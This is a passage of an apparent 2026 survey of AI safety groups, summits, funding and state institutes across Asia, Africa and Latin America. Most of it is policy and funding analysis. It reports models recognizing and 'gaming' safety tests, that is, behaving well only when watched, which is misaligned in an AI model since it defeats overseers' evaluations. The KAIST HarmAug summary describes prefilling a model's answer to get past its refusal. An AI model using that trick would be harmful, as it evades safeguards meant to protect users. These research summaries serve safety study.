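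The community groups are more informal. Bengaluru has reading groups and a shared workspace, and one organizer has started holding events in Hyderabad. AI safety was one of four themes at EA India Talks' May 2026 online conference, *EA India Virtual*. These groups can operate cheaply; one safety retreat cost about $35 per person for food and lodging.

Research training is the weakest part. AI Safety India asked for money on Manifund for a beginners' course, followed by an in-person fellowship similar to MATS and then help with papers. The funding proposal doesn't show that the fellowship took place, but applicants could check by asking to speak to former fellows. Impact Academy used to train people in India but switched to a global fellowship. A local program like MATS would help people who can't get visas for London or Berkeley, but it would need several senior supervisors willing to spend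 months in India.

### The summit and the events around it

The summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026. Official delegations came from more than 80 countries, and Seth Associates' *India AI Summit* (2026) reports 60 ministerial-level representatives and over 500 AI experts and chief executives. Entry was free and the organizers accepted late applications, so students and small nonprofits could take part. According to a participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, Chinese participation was "almost nonexistent" because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year. The summit produced about $200 billion in investment pledges, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026).

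The government organized the summit around seven themes, which it called chakras:

- sharing AI resources such as computing power more widely
- social empowerment
- economic growth and social good
- secure and trusted AI
- AI for science
- skills and education
- energy-efficient and sustainable AI

More than 100 countries had taken part in working groups on these themes, according to the Press Information Bureau (2026). Safety was therefore an official topic, but one broad enough to cover anything from deepfakes to loss of control. Governance sessions at the main venue dealt mostly with jobs, bias and who owns computing power, and no track covered severe risks. Some panelists discussed those risks more openly in private than on stage.

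Safety groups organized their own events. On 4 February, Indian organizations presented their work and priorities at BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety and Governance Virtual Event*. About 180 people joined a WhatsApp group, and some built tools for searching the summit's confusing schedule. Indian organizers held and paid for a safety mixer on 17 February. About 80 people registered, and the organizers put 15 to 20 people on a waiting list because the venue was small. Only 30 to 40 came, so hosts of free events should accept more people than the room holds.

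AI Safety Connect, a larger event at a Delhi hotel on 18 and 19 February, drew about 250 policymakers, researchers and company leaders. SaferAI presented estimates of the risks from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and CeSIA helped run a workshop on red lines. Newcomers could talk to speakers such as Stuart Russell after sessions, which would have been hard at the main venue. But most participants in the red-lines workshop already agreed, and nobody worked out how governments would enforce a limit.

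### Broad agreement and no obligations

When the summit closed, 88 countries had signed the New Delhi Declaration, according to ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026). They included the United States and Britain, which India had won over after both refused to sign in Paris. China also signed. Within days the total had reached 89 countries and the EU, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

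The declaration, printed in Free Press Journal's *AI Impact Summit 2026*, starts from the idea that AI fulfills its promise only when all of humanity shares the benefits. Its practical results include a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI and a Global AI Impact Commons for sharing innovations. *AI Impact Summit 2026 Champions Global Cooperation for Humanity's Benefit* (2026) describes both as voluntary.

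India has a serious argument for this agenda. A country without computing power, data or trained officials can't check what an AI company tells it, so under a strict treaty it would depend on other countries' checks. IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports that Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, told a UN meeting in Geneva in July that developing countries had to close such gaps before they could take a meaningful part in governing AI. Shrivastava later objected to the United States and China setting safety rules between themselves. A voluntary declaration that both of them sign at least keeps other countries in the discussion.

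Critics answer that the declaration imposes no obligations. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI") counted the word "voluntary" 15 times, more often than any other word except "AI". It contrasted this with recent remarks by three company leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had asked for minimum international standards, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that an enforceable treaty that included China was possible. CeSIA partly blamed the American government, which rejected global governance of AI "totally", but argued that other countries could go ahead without the United States.

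The critics are right that wider access doesn't require every promise to be voluntary. Governments could have agreed to tell one another about serious AI incidents, for example, which would have cost a poor country little and helped its officials learn. American opposition doesn't fully explain the omission. As of September, India had not signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, although the call's demand for expertise in every region is close to what India wants.

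### What an organizer can gain from a summit

A local group has the best chance of meeting officials some months before a summit, while they are preparing it and need speakers, partners and ideas. Once the declaration is nearly final, the group can still offer to help carry it out. The officials' attention has made a difference if they later create a safety post, budget or rule that they hadn't already planned.

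Introductions made at an event can easily lead to nothing. *What 300 conversations taught us about community building* estimates that an organizer has to talk to about 150 people to find two who would make good co-founders, because their skills, interests and timing all have to match. AI Safety Connect brought together more than 150 people in two days. A year later, an organizer should be able to name people who met there and have since written a paper together, hired one another or started a group.

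Foreign funders attend summits as well, but India's foreign-funding law can stop a new nonprofit from accepting their money, so an organizer should find out beforehand who could legally receive a grant. Funding that still supports work a year after the summit matters more than a payment that covers only the event. Press attention also matters more if it lasts, with journalists still calling when there is no summit to report on.

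The Indian conference organizers suggest comparing events by their cost per person who moves into new work. A $100,000 conference that helps ten people do so would cost $10,000 per person. The mixer in Delhi surely cost less than $10,000 in total, so it would beat this benchmark if even one person moved into safety work because of it. The organizers could find out by asking all 30 to 40 people next February.

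All these tests require a record of what was planned before the summit. Without one, an organizer can easily credit the summit with a program the government had approved a year earlier.

### What changed by December 2026

| | Evidence since the summit | Did the summit cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| New posts | Carnegie India's one-year policy program | Unclear, and the program isn't specific to safety |
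| Grants | A hackathon with foreign funding, but apparently no new projects under the IndiaAI Mission | Possible for the hackathon |
| Laws | A promised consultation paper, now late | Probably not |
| Research groups | No clear example of a new one with paid staff | – |

Several government steps that look like results of the summit began before it. In March, the parliamentary committee recommended exploring a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI, but it had heard its last witnesses in January. The guidelines of November 2025 had already proposed the inter-ministerial group on AI set up in 2026. Two weeks before the summit, the government presented the 2026–27 budget, which halved the IndiaAI Mission's funding, as *IT committee flags funding cuts and delays* reports.

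SuperKalam's *Safe & Trusted AI* (2026) reports that a government release in July listed commitments by frontier AI companies and a guidance note on governance among the summit's results. But on 21 September, the IT ministry still saw no reason to slow down and wanted to concentrate on applications, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). Ministry officials also pointed out that companies already have to report safety incidents.

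The tone changed in October, when Shrivastava called for proper regulation and mentioned Claude Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The next day, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days that would form the basis of India's AI regulations, including on safety and security. He expected industry to do much of the regulating itself, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). The paper had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced models as the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). As in Germany, new models and incidents seem to have influenced officials more than any event that safety groups had prepared for.

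The independent groups have achieved somewhat more. By May, the *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* had a site in Bengaluru and support from Schmidt Sciences. The best teams had a chance to join Apart's fellowship, which offers the mentoring that Indian organizers say people want. Whether this progress lasts depends on how many of those teams are still working on safety next year.

The late consultation paper gives these groups another chance. Vaishnaw also plans a list of approved companies, and only those companies will be able to bid for government AI projects. A safety group could propose that companies pass a test in several Indian languages before joining the list, and could build a first version of the test with a university. Renting eight chips for a week would cost roughly $1,700 if the group could get the IndiaAI Mission's average price of about ₹115 per chip per hour. Paying native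 speakers to check the answers would be harder.

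## Working alongside state institutes in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan

Japan, Singapore and South Korea all had AI safety institutes running by the end of 2024, while India's still seems to be barely operating. Japan opened its institute in February 2024, Singapore gave the role to a university center in May, and South Korea opened its institute in November. Taiwan's digital ministry had set up an AI evaluation center in December 2023.

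An independent group in any of these places has to find work that the state institute and the large companies leave undone. That may mean publishing critical tests of named models, training beginners, or studying loss-of-control risks while officials concentrate on helping businesses adopt AI. The group doesn't need to campaign for an institute, as German groups did.

### Japan's rich institute and unpaid researchers

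Japan's institute is part of the IPA, a government agency that promotes information technology and answers to the economy ministry. Its funding rose from ¥380 million in the 2024 supplementary budget to ¥8.8 billion (about $56 million) in the next one, according to Koskinen's *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*. It had 31 staff in April 2026, some of whom also held other posts, and the government wants it to have about 200. The institute has published guides to evaluation and red-teaming and an open-source testing tool, but no evaluations of frontier models.

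Local safety groups get none of this money. The institute has no grant program, and the government pays for outside safety research through programs designed for companies and consortia. Koskinen, the volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, estimated what the main groups have:

| Group | People | Money | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiba AI Lab | About 35 researchers | Almost none | Technical research, some of it presented at ICML and ICLR |
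| Independent researchers | About 25 | Almost none | Technical research and governance |
| AI Safety Tokyo | 6 board members | Almost none | Monthly seminars, governance work, conferences |
| AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) | 6 board members | Almost none | Monthly panel talks |
| AGI Hub | 4 board members | $1,250 a month for one employee | Public awareness |
| TARA Tokyo | 3 part-time teaching assistants | About half a full-time salary | A technical course |

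Japan's independent groups together have the equivalent of 2.5 full-time paid jobs. Koskinen thinks another $2.1 million, less than 4% of the institute's latest budget, could raise that to 44 in 2027. Koskinen's own group would benefit, so a funder should check the arithmetic. The money comes to about $51,000 per additional job, but Koskinen estimates that a mid-career researcher costs $60,000 a year to employ. Even that is based on average Japanese research pay, and a good machine-learning researcher could probably earn more at a technology company in Tokyo. A cautious funder could start with $426,000, Koskinen's minimum for relieving the groups' worst bottlenecks, which would pay for about seven people.

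Foreign funders have shown little interest. People close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 grant applications this year and received only tiny grants for event venues. Koskinen also knows of about a dozen researchers who came to Japan, worked independently for six months, couldn't get funding and left the field.

The community is therefore setting up a nonprofit to apply for money on everyone's behalf. If 20 people each apply to five funders, they write 100 applications. With the nonprofit, they would write 20 applications to it, and it would write five to the funders. This would save a lot of time, but a funder's refusal would then affect all 20 people. The nonprofit would also need outside judges, because otherwise largely the same people would distribute and receive the money.

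Tokyo has lost its main AI safety conference. In 2023, the AI safety company Conjecture and the Tokyo company Araya held a first meeting, planned for 30 to 40 people, according to *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*. AI Safety Tokyo then organized the Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS), which had 18 talks over two days in 2024. The event page *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025* lists 169 attendees for a single afternoon the next year. In May 2026, the conference moved to Oxford, with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Noeon Research as partners and MATS as sponsor, according to *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026*. Koskinen blames the move on the lack of a funded community in Tokyo. Because even a successful conference can leave, a funder who wants one to stay should pay for a local organizer as well as the venue.

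AI Safety Tokyo's seminars are less likely to move away. The group began in January 2023 with weekly meetings, which its *自己紹介* ("self-introduction") describes as its central activity. The meetings are now monthly. At one of them, Yusuke Hayashi of ALIGN presented *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), which he wrote with Koichi Takahashi.

Hayashi and Takahashi study AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable explanation of its surroundings, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but researchers use it to reason about very capable AI. A variant called Self-AIXI learns partly by predicting its own actions. Hayashi and Takahashi show that one term in its mathematics can be read as "empowerment", a measure of how much an agent's actions affect what it later observes.

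Safety researchers usually expect an AI to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. If Hayashi and Takahashi are right, an agent might also seek control because of how it explores and learns, so giving it a harmless goal might not prevent this. The proof concerns an ideal agent and doesn't establish that today's language models behave this way. A state institute that writes guides for businesses is unlikely to do this kind of work.

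ALIGN also differs from most Western safety groups in its aims. In January 2026, it set up a chapter to promote "symbiosis", meaning that people and AI systems should flourish together and protect each other's well-being. This may appeal to Japanese researchers who are put off by talk of control, but the group still has to explain what would protect people from an AI that did not pursue symbiosis. Tohoku University's *AI共生社会研究部門 [Society and AI Research Division]* combines alignment research with work on rules for using advanced AI. A post there would give a safety researcher a salary, which the volunteer groups can't offer.

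### South Korea after the Seoul summit

The May 2024 summit in Seoul quickly led to AI safety work in South Korea. Six months later, the government opened its institute inside ETRI, a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications, and 24 companies, universities and research bodies formed a consortium around it. Samsung and the internet company Naver were among the 16 companies that made safety commitments at the summit. Within a month, Naver published a safety framework in which it promised to evaluate its most capable models every three months, or sooner if their abilities grew sixfold. A small group wouldn't need special access to ask Naver each quarter what it had found.

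The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis. It also requires companies to label AI-generated content and to manage the risks of "high-impact" uses, such as medical devices and loan decisions. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce risks throughout the models' lives. This duty applies only to models that are trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and meet other criteria. When the law took effect, the science ministry said that no model on the market met all the criteria.

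The penalties are also far smaller than the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, and other South Korean groups complained that this law does little for the people whom AI affects. It mostly puts duties on companies that develop AI or sell services based on it, so a hospital or employer that merely uses a system may have few. South Korea's digital rights groups know the law well and have years of experience with privacy and surveillance, so a new safety group would benefit from working with them. Before the government starts imposing fines, they could jointly ask for a lower computing threshold and a duty to report serious incidents.

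Universities do most of the independent technical work. In *HarmAug* (2024), Lee, Seong and colleagues, most of them at the technical university KAIST, looked for a cheaper way to filter harmful requests. Companies often use a second AI model as a filter, but a good one can be too large for a phone or too expensive for a small company. The researchers wanted to train a small filter to copy a large one, but had too few examples of harmful requests.

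The researchers used a language model to write more harmful requests. The model would normally refuse, so they began its answer with words such as "I have an idea for a prompt", and it usually completed the sentence. Another model answered these requests, and the large filter labeled the requests and answers for use as training data. The small filter, with 435 million parameters, did about as well as filters with more than 7 billion, using less than a quarter of the computation.

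A small filter trained this way will also copy the large one's mistakes, but a Korean company could use the method without the institute's help. South Korea mainly lacks an organization that connects such researchers with one another and the digital rights groups. A student group with a part-time organizer could start doing this.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's institute is the Digital Trust Centre, which started with S$50 million and is based at Nanyang Technological University. It works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government's technology regulator. Singapore AISI's *About us* lists technical testing among the institute's main areas.

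Singapore's government has commercial reasons to care about AI safety. The country can't outspend the largest AI powers, as its digital minister explained in Teo (2026), *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, so it wants to attract companies by being a place where people trust AI. It can also host American and Chinese researchers who would find it awkward to meet in each other's countries.

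On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met there to agree on what safety researchers should study. Eight scientists had prepared a draft, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing. They took ideas from the International AI Safety Report and from research agendas by companies, academics and government institutes. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the organizers revised the text several times. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, sorted the agreed topics into three areas:

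- Risk assessment covers how likely and how severe a harm is, for example whether a model could substantially help someone carry out a cyberattack.
- Development covers deciding how a system should behave, building it to do so and verifying the result.
- Control covers monitoring a system after release and intervening when something goes wrong.

Contributors took part in the Consensus as individuals, not on behalf of governments or companies, though they included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. Max Tegmark, one of the organizers, told Euronews that the Paris summit had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

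The agreement was easier to reach because it left out policy. Researchers can agree that someone should study loss of control while disagreeing about whether to stop a company's next model. The Consensus also argues that rivals can share some safety research without giving up much, as Boeing and Airbus do with information about accidents. This argument is most convincing for testing methods, and less so for research that would also make a model more useful to customers.

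A second meeting in May 2026 produced an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It added a fourth area, society's resilience to AI failures and misuse, because efforts to prevent harm had left gaps. Bengio and colleagues also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so better research won't help much unless companies have stronger reasons to use it. Five of the 14 people on the new steering committee work at Chinese organizations, and the contributors include staff of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance.

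Teo mentioned offers of funding for the research priorities at the 2026 meeting. The best evidence of the Consensus's influence would be a list of projects funded because of it, especially those with both Chinese and Western researchers.

### The Singapore AI Safety Hub

The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) opened in early 2025 as a shared office and community space, and counted 112 people at its launch party. It had the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff in December 2025 and ten by the following autumn, when it planned to double its staff within months. These figures come from SASH's job advertisement, *Head of Operations*, in which SASH also claims up to 6,000 applicants for each round of its programs.

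SASH's first residential fellowship ended on 4 December 2026. Fellows received S$5,000 a month, housing, travel and up to $30,000 of computing power per project, according to SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open*. Mentors came from institutions including Tsinghua, Fudan, Oxford and the National University of Singapore. Few fellowships elsewhere let a beginner work with both Chinese and Western supervisors. It is too early to know what the fellows will do next.

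Neo Research, an evaluator that SASH launched, does work that neither Chinese companies nor most Western institutes publish. In June 2026, it reported on whether models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI detect that they are being tested. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. The researchers used a test from Anthropic in which a model faces a threat to its goals or its continued operation. DeepSeek's V4 Pro generated reasoning that described its scenario as probably fictional.

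*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Anthropic's test is well known, so some models may have recognized it from their training data. Testing the models on unfamiliar scenarios would show whether the problem is more general. Even so, the result is useful to officials in any country whose companies use Chinese models.

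SASH has also built a portable device to demonstrate inference verification, which means checking what an AI data center is running. China and the United States would need something like this to check each other's compliance with an agreement. Showing that a small device works is much easier than getting either country to install one in its data centers.

SASH still depends on London, an established hub. Its founder lives mainly there, and SASH is setting up a British charity. Its growth therefore doesn't prove that a purely local organization elsewhere in Asia can expand this quickly.

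### Taiwan's alignment assemblies

An alignment assembly is a public deliberation about how AI should behave or how society should govern it. The Collective Intelligence Project, an American nonprofit, began organizing them in 2023 with partners including Taiwan's digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang.

For an assembly on AI and trustworthy information in March 2024, the ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers. From the people who volunteered, it chose a group that resembled the population, and 447 took part. They met online in rooms of about ten, on a Stanford University platform whose software managed the discussion. They read background material, discussed proposals and questioned experts.

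Tang reported that more than 85% of the assembly's participants supported measures against fraudulent online advertising, such as making platforms verify advertisers and share liability for victims' losses. In July, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that imposed similar duties. Fake celebrity advertisements had already made fraud a political problem, so Taiwan would probably have acted anyway, but the assembly showed legislators that ordinary people would accept strict rules for platforms after hearing the arguments.

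The 447 participants resembled the population in characteristics such as age and region, but probably not in their interest in the subject, since they had all volunteered. They also knew about scams from their own lives, whereas participants in an assembly on loss of control over AI would depend much more on the background material, and whoever wrote it could influence the result. An independent group could offer to write the strongest arguments on each side and publish them in advance. Tang left the ministry in May 2024, so a group that wants another assembly has to persuade a different minister.

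Taiwan's technical researchers are mostly at universities. *Safe LoRA* (2024), by Hsu, Tsai and colleagues at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University and IBM, addresses how a model often loses some of its safeguards when a company trains it further for its own purposes, even on harmless data.

Their method compares the model's parameters before and after its developer trained it to be safe. The difference gives a rough direction for "safer" in each layer of the network. If a company's changes to a layer point too far from that direction, the method keeps only the part of the changes that lies along it. This needs no extra training or data. In the experiments, models stayed about as safe as the original even after training on purely harmful examples. But someone who wants an unsafe model can skip the method, so it protects careless companies but doesn't protect the public from malicious ones.

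Taiwan has much less access to international bodies than its research would justify. It has had no seat at the UN since 1971, when the People's Republic of China took over China's seat, so its government can't join the UN's talks on AI governance. It is also outside the international network of AI safety institutes, and none of the contributors to the 2025 Singapore Consensus gave a Taiwanese affiliation. Its researchers can still publish with foreign colleagues, join fellowships abroad and contribute to open-source tests. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so any serious plan to track them needs its cooperation.

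### Access and independence

Singapore is the clearest example of what a group can gain from being close to the state. SASH has published research with the Singaporean and South Korean governments, and the minister mentioned it by name at the 2026 meeting. The American research nonprofit FAR.AI opened an office there in July and is studying with IMDA how chatbots persuade people, according to its press release *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026). An unknown group would need years to get meetings with officials on its own, and Chinese researchers may find it easier to attend an event that a friendly government supports.

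The drawbacks are harder to see, because a group that avoids criticizing a ministry leaves no record of what it didn't publish. Singapore's foreign interference law adds to the pressure, since the government can designate a group as politically significant, make it disclose foreign donations and restrict them further. A safety group that depends on foreign grants therefore has good reason to stay out of domestic disputes. Teo announced that Singapore also plans to accredit independent AI testers. Accreditation could bring them customers, but it would also give the state a say in which critics count as trustworthy.

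Japan's groups have the opposite problem. Their institute gives them nothing, so they are free to criticize it. Koskinen, for example, points out that many of its leaders are still executives at large technology companies. But Koskinen also hopes to get money from the institute, and may soften the criticism if that succeeds.

Before starting a joint project, a group can protect itself with an agreement that lets it publish its results without approval, after giving the ministry perhaps 30 days to point out errors or security risks. It should also keep enough other income to survive if the partnership ends. Testing open-weight models suits independent work especially well because it requires nobody's permission.

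SASH plans to turn Neo Research into a separate company, which should help because an organization that brings officials and Chinese researchers together needs their goodwill, while an evaluator may have to publish results they dislike. The new company will need its own income, though, and if that comes from the developers whose models it tests, it will have a different conflict of interest.

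## Starting with little local money in Africa and Latin America

AI safety groups in Africa and Latin America rely almost entirely on foreign donors, and most have only a few part-time staff or volunteers. They can't expect government funding soon. Japan's independent safety groups are poor too, but their government already spends heavily on AI safety and could one day fund them.

### Money, computing power and pay

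Local funders rarely pay for this work. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a 2026 survey of the region by a Brazilian researcher, found no funding line for safety at the main public science councils in Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico. It estimates that Coefficient Giving has spent roughly $800,000 on building up safety work across the region, less than ML4Good received in a single grant. Small sums can be hard to raise too. AI Safety Nigeria's *Learn & Launch* asked for $2,500 to run monthly training and mentoring, and had raised nothing with 28 days left.

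A new group should buy access to a company's model before it buys machines, because access is cheaper for a short project. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) gives early 2026 prices of $4,500 to $9,000 for a machine for a mid-sized open-weight model, and $40,000 to $300,000 or more for refurbished equipment for the largest ones. At $10 per million output tokens (words or parts of words), 50 million tokens from a company's model cost $500. The paper estimates $6,000 a month for such a project, which its own inputs don't support, though failed runs and additional models would raise the cost above $500.

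Research pay is also low. BAISH, the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, advertises a six-month research scholarship that pays $600 a month for 20 hours a week, or about $7 an hour. A good Argentine programmer can earn several times that working remotely for an American company.

A group can run short of money when its local currency loses value or when local prices rise faster than the dollar. The Nigerian naira lost about two-thirds of its value against the dollar between mid-2023 and early 2024, so a group with savings in naira could afford only a third as much foreign computing. In Argentina, prices more than doubled during 2024 while the official price of a dollar rose by only about 28%, so the same rent and food cost about 70% more in dollars. Saving in dollars would have protected the Nigerian group, but an Argentine group with dollar savings would still have needed a larger reserve.

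Governments mostly want AI for development. The African Union's 2024 strategy aims to speed up the use of AI in farming, education and health. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced $50 million to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) cites a finding that only 26.8% of the states measured had taken any concrete action on safety, accuracy or reliability.

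### ILINA and AI Safety South Africa

The ILINA Program in Nairobi has introduced African students and graduates to global catastrophic risks since 2022. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, is a Kenyan legal scholar doing a PhD at Cambridge. Participants take a seminar in person or online, and some then do research with a mentor. In *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, the program asked donors for a $12,000 stipend for each junior fellow, plus travel. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative receives the money as fiscal sponsor.

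ILINA's alumni have joined programs such as GovAI's research fellowship, but the funding request doesn't give the number of people it has trained or how many found jobs, and a donor should ask for both figures. The program was still recruiting in 2026, when the listing *Junior Research Fellowship* offered governance and technical tracks.

The ILINA Program's priorities seem to have become more practical. The topics in its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* included how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risk. A year later, in *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, ILINA put African AI policymaking first and asked for projects that turn evidence, such as test results, into recommendations, which officials could use even if they don't share ILINA's worries about extinction.

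AI Safety South Africa, in Cape Town, appears to have grown out of a local group that was active by 2024. It has run two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each. In the organization's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, founder Leo Hyams claims to have helped at least ten people move into AI safety, including an engineer at BlueDot and a MATS fellow. The organization has received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general costs and $134,000 from the British AI Security Institute for research on evaluation.

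Its largest program so far is a three-month fellowship on how AI systems and people can cooperate, which ran from January to April 2026. The organizers budgeted $20,500 per fellow, nearly half of it for stipends. They hoped for 12 to 15 fellows but ended up with ten, about 1% of applicants, according to *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* from the Cooperative AI Foundation, one of the program's funders. One fellow built a test of whether AI agents can identify when they may share private information.

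The fellows came from eight countries, of which only South Africa and Sudan are in Africa. So a program in Cape Town doesn't necessarily train many Africans, but it does bring mentors and visitors to the city and give researchers who can't get an American or British visa somewhere to meet. Other programs have followed. The research organization PIBBSS chose Cape Town for a fellowship running from November 2026 to February 2027, according to *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship*.

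The University of Cape Town provides a more permanent base. In September 2025, it launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organization. The British and Canadian governments fund the hub, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* lists targets that outsiders can check: train at least 20 researchers from seven countries, produce six publications and influence policy in two African countries. The university also plans an honours course in technical AI safety. But a major part of the hub's current work is about how AI harms women and girls, so a student who wants to study loss of control should ask who could supervise that research.

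### Kenya's seat in the international network

Kenya is the international network's only African member, but it doesn't have an AI safety institute like Britain's. Research ICT Africa wrote in September 2025 that Africa still had no dedicated one. Kenyans have written tasks for the network's joint tests but apparently haven't run the models themselves.

Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, calls Kenya's participation an encouraging first step. Orembo works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. Kenya's communications regulator has also set up a sandbox, a scheme for supervising new AI products. But Orembo says the country still lacks the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier models, contribute its own benchmarks and test independently.

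Orembo suggests a regional institute under the African Union because few of the continent's 54 countries could staff one alone. The UCT AI Initiative's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) also proposes an African institute, along with early-warning systems that use tests in at least 25 African languages. Sharing specialists makes sense, but the African Union relies heavily on foreign donors, and its members would have to agree on a host and a budget. Kenya could act sooner by asking the network to let a Nairobi university run the models in the next joint test.

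### Condor Camp and the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub

Condor Camp began in Brazil around 2022 as a short residential program for talented students interested in the world's largest problems. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* records a grant of $301,197. By its third camp, in Mexico City, the program focused on AI safety. Seven of the 17 Brazilian participants attended FGV, according to the university. Condor also helped ML4Good run a bootcamp in Brazil, as *ML4Good Brasil applications open* announced.

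The results were modest. Condor Camp's *AI Safety Camp South Africa* reports that 4% of alumni had AI safety positions and 32% had shifted toward safety careers. About 70% answered the follow-up survey. Two alumni wrote a handbook on interpretability and started a class on the subject at their university in Rio de Janeiro, which may outlast the camps.

In November 2024, Condor took its camp to South Africa. Six of the 24 participants were soon building safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch, and two worked on evaluations for the British institute. Eight applied for entry-level positions, and two reached the later stages of hiring. Five participants saw funding as an obstacle to a safety career before the camp, and ten did afterwards, probably because they had learned how few paid jobs there were.

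Condor Camp has since wound down, as has the AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. Some experienced people have also left the region, including Renan Araújo, who worked on Condor Camp and is now at the American think tank IAPS.

The largest surviving community is BAISH, which began in 2024 around the University of Buenos Aires. Its members take courses, re-create recent safety papers in code and do research. More than 80 people have taken part in its courses, and its monthly social events usually draw 50 to 80. Six people held its first research scholarships in late 2025, and it planned 15 places for the second round. BAISH says in *Help the Argentinian AI Safety community grow* that it helped at least five members, including its own directors, into full-time safety jobs and 20 into outside fellowships and training programs. Eight of those 20 went to ML4Good, a program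 for people at an early stage.

BAISH lists four grants totaling $60,500, from BlueDot, Kairos, Coefficient Giving and the platform grantmaking.ai. Its sixteen volunteers do most of the work. In 2026 it asked for $27,000 to employ a full-time community lead and a part-time operations lead for six months. Its existing grants didn't allow salaries, so the directors were paying a part-time operations lead and community managers out of their own donations. Funders who have already paid for the courses would probably get more from funding these salaries than from funding another course.

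Bogotá has the same shortage of organizers. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* describes a hackathon weekend in June 2026 that drew 179 applicants and 33 participants. It cost $104 per participant, and two of the region's three winning teams came from Bogotá. Of the 16 survey respondents, 14 said they were trying to move into AI safety. The organizer used AI agents to build the website and draft invitations, but still found that the main limit was time, not talent or money.

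Work in Spanish also covers catastrophes that don't involve AI. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish organization formed around 2023, studies global catastrophic risks for Spanish-speaking countries. One of its early reports was about how Argentina could keep feeding people if a nuclear war or volcanic eruption blocked much of the sunlight. It mainly does research and doesn't run a large training program. The organization was still active in 2026, and its work may interest civil protection officials who have never thought about AI.

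### What a trained researcher costs

The South African camp cost $61,004, or about $2,540 per participant. Suppose a funder pays for another camp like it, then sends six of the 24 participants to a fellowship that costs $20,500 per person, as Cape Town's does. The total is about $184,000. If four of the six become safety researchers, the funder will have spent about $46,000 per researcher. That success rate is optimistic for people who were beginners a few months earlier, and some of them might have entered the field anyway.

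The table shows what happens if some of the four then move abroad. In the last row, the funder also pays for two local jobs for a year, at the $36,000 a year that BAISH budgets for senior staff. Without these jobs, three of the four would have left.

| Where the four researchers go | Total cost | Cost per researcher anywhere | Cost per researcher who stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stay | $184,000 | $46,000 | $46,000 |
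| Two leave | $184,000 | $46,000 | $92,000 |
| Three leave | $184,000 | $46,000 | $184,000 |
| One leaves, two take the new jobs | $256,000 | $64,000 | $85,000 |

If three of the four researchers leave South Africa, the cost per remaining researcher quadruples. That matters to a funder who wants a community there, but not to one who only wants more safety researchers in the world. Adding two jobs then raises the total cost by 39% but cuts the cost per remaining researcher by more than half. The jobs will need funding again the following year, so the funder should look early for a university or ministry that could take them over.

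### A definition of severe harm from Africa

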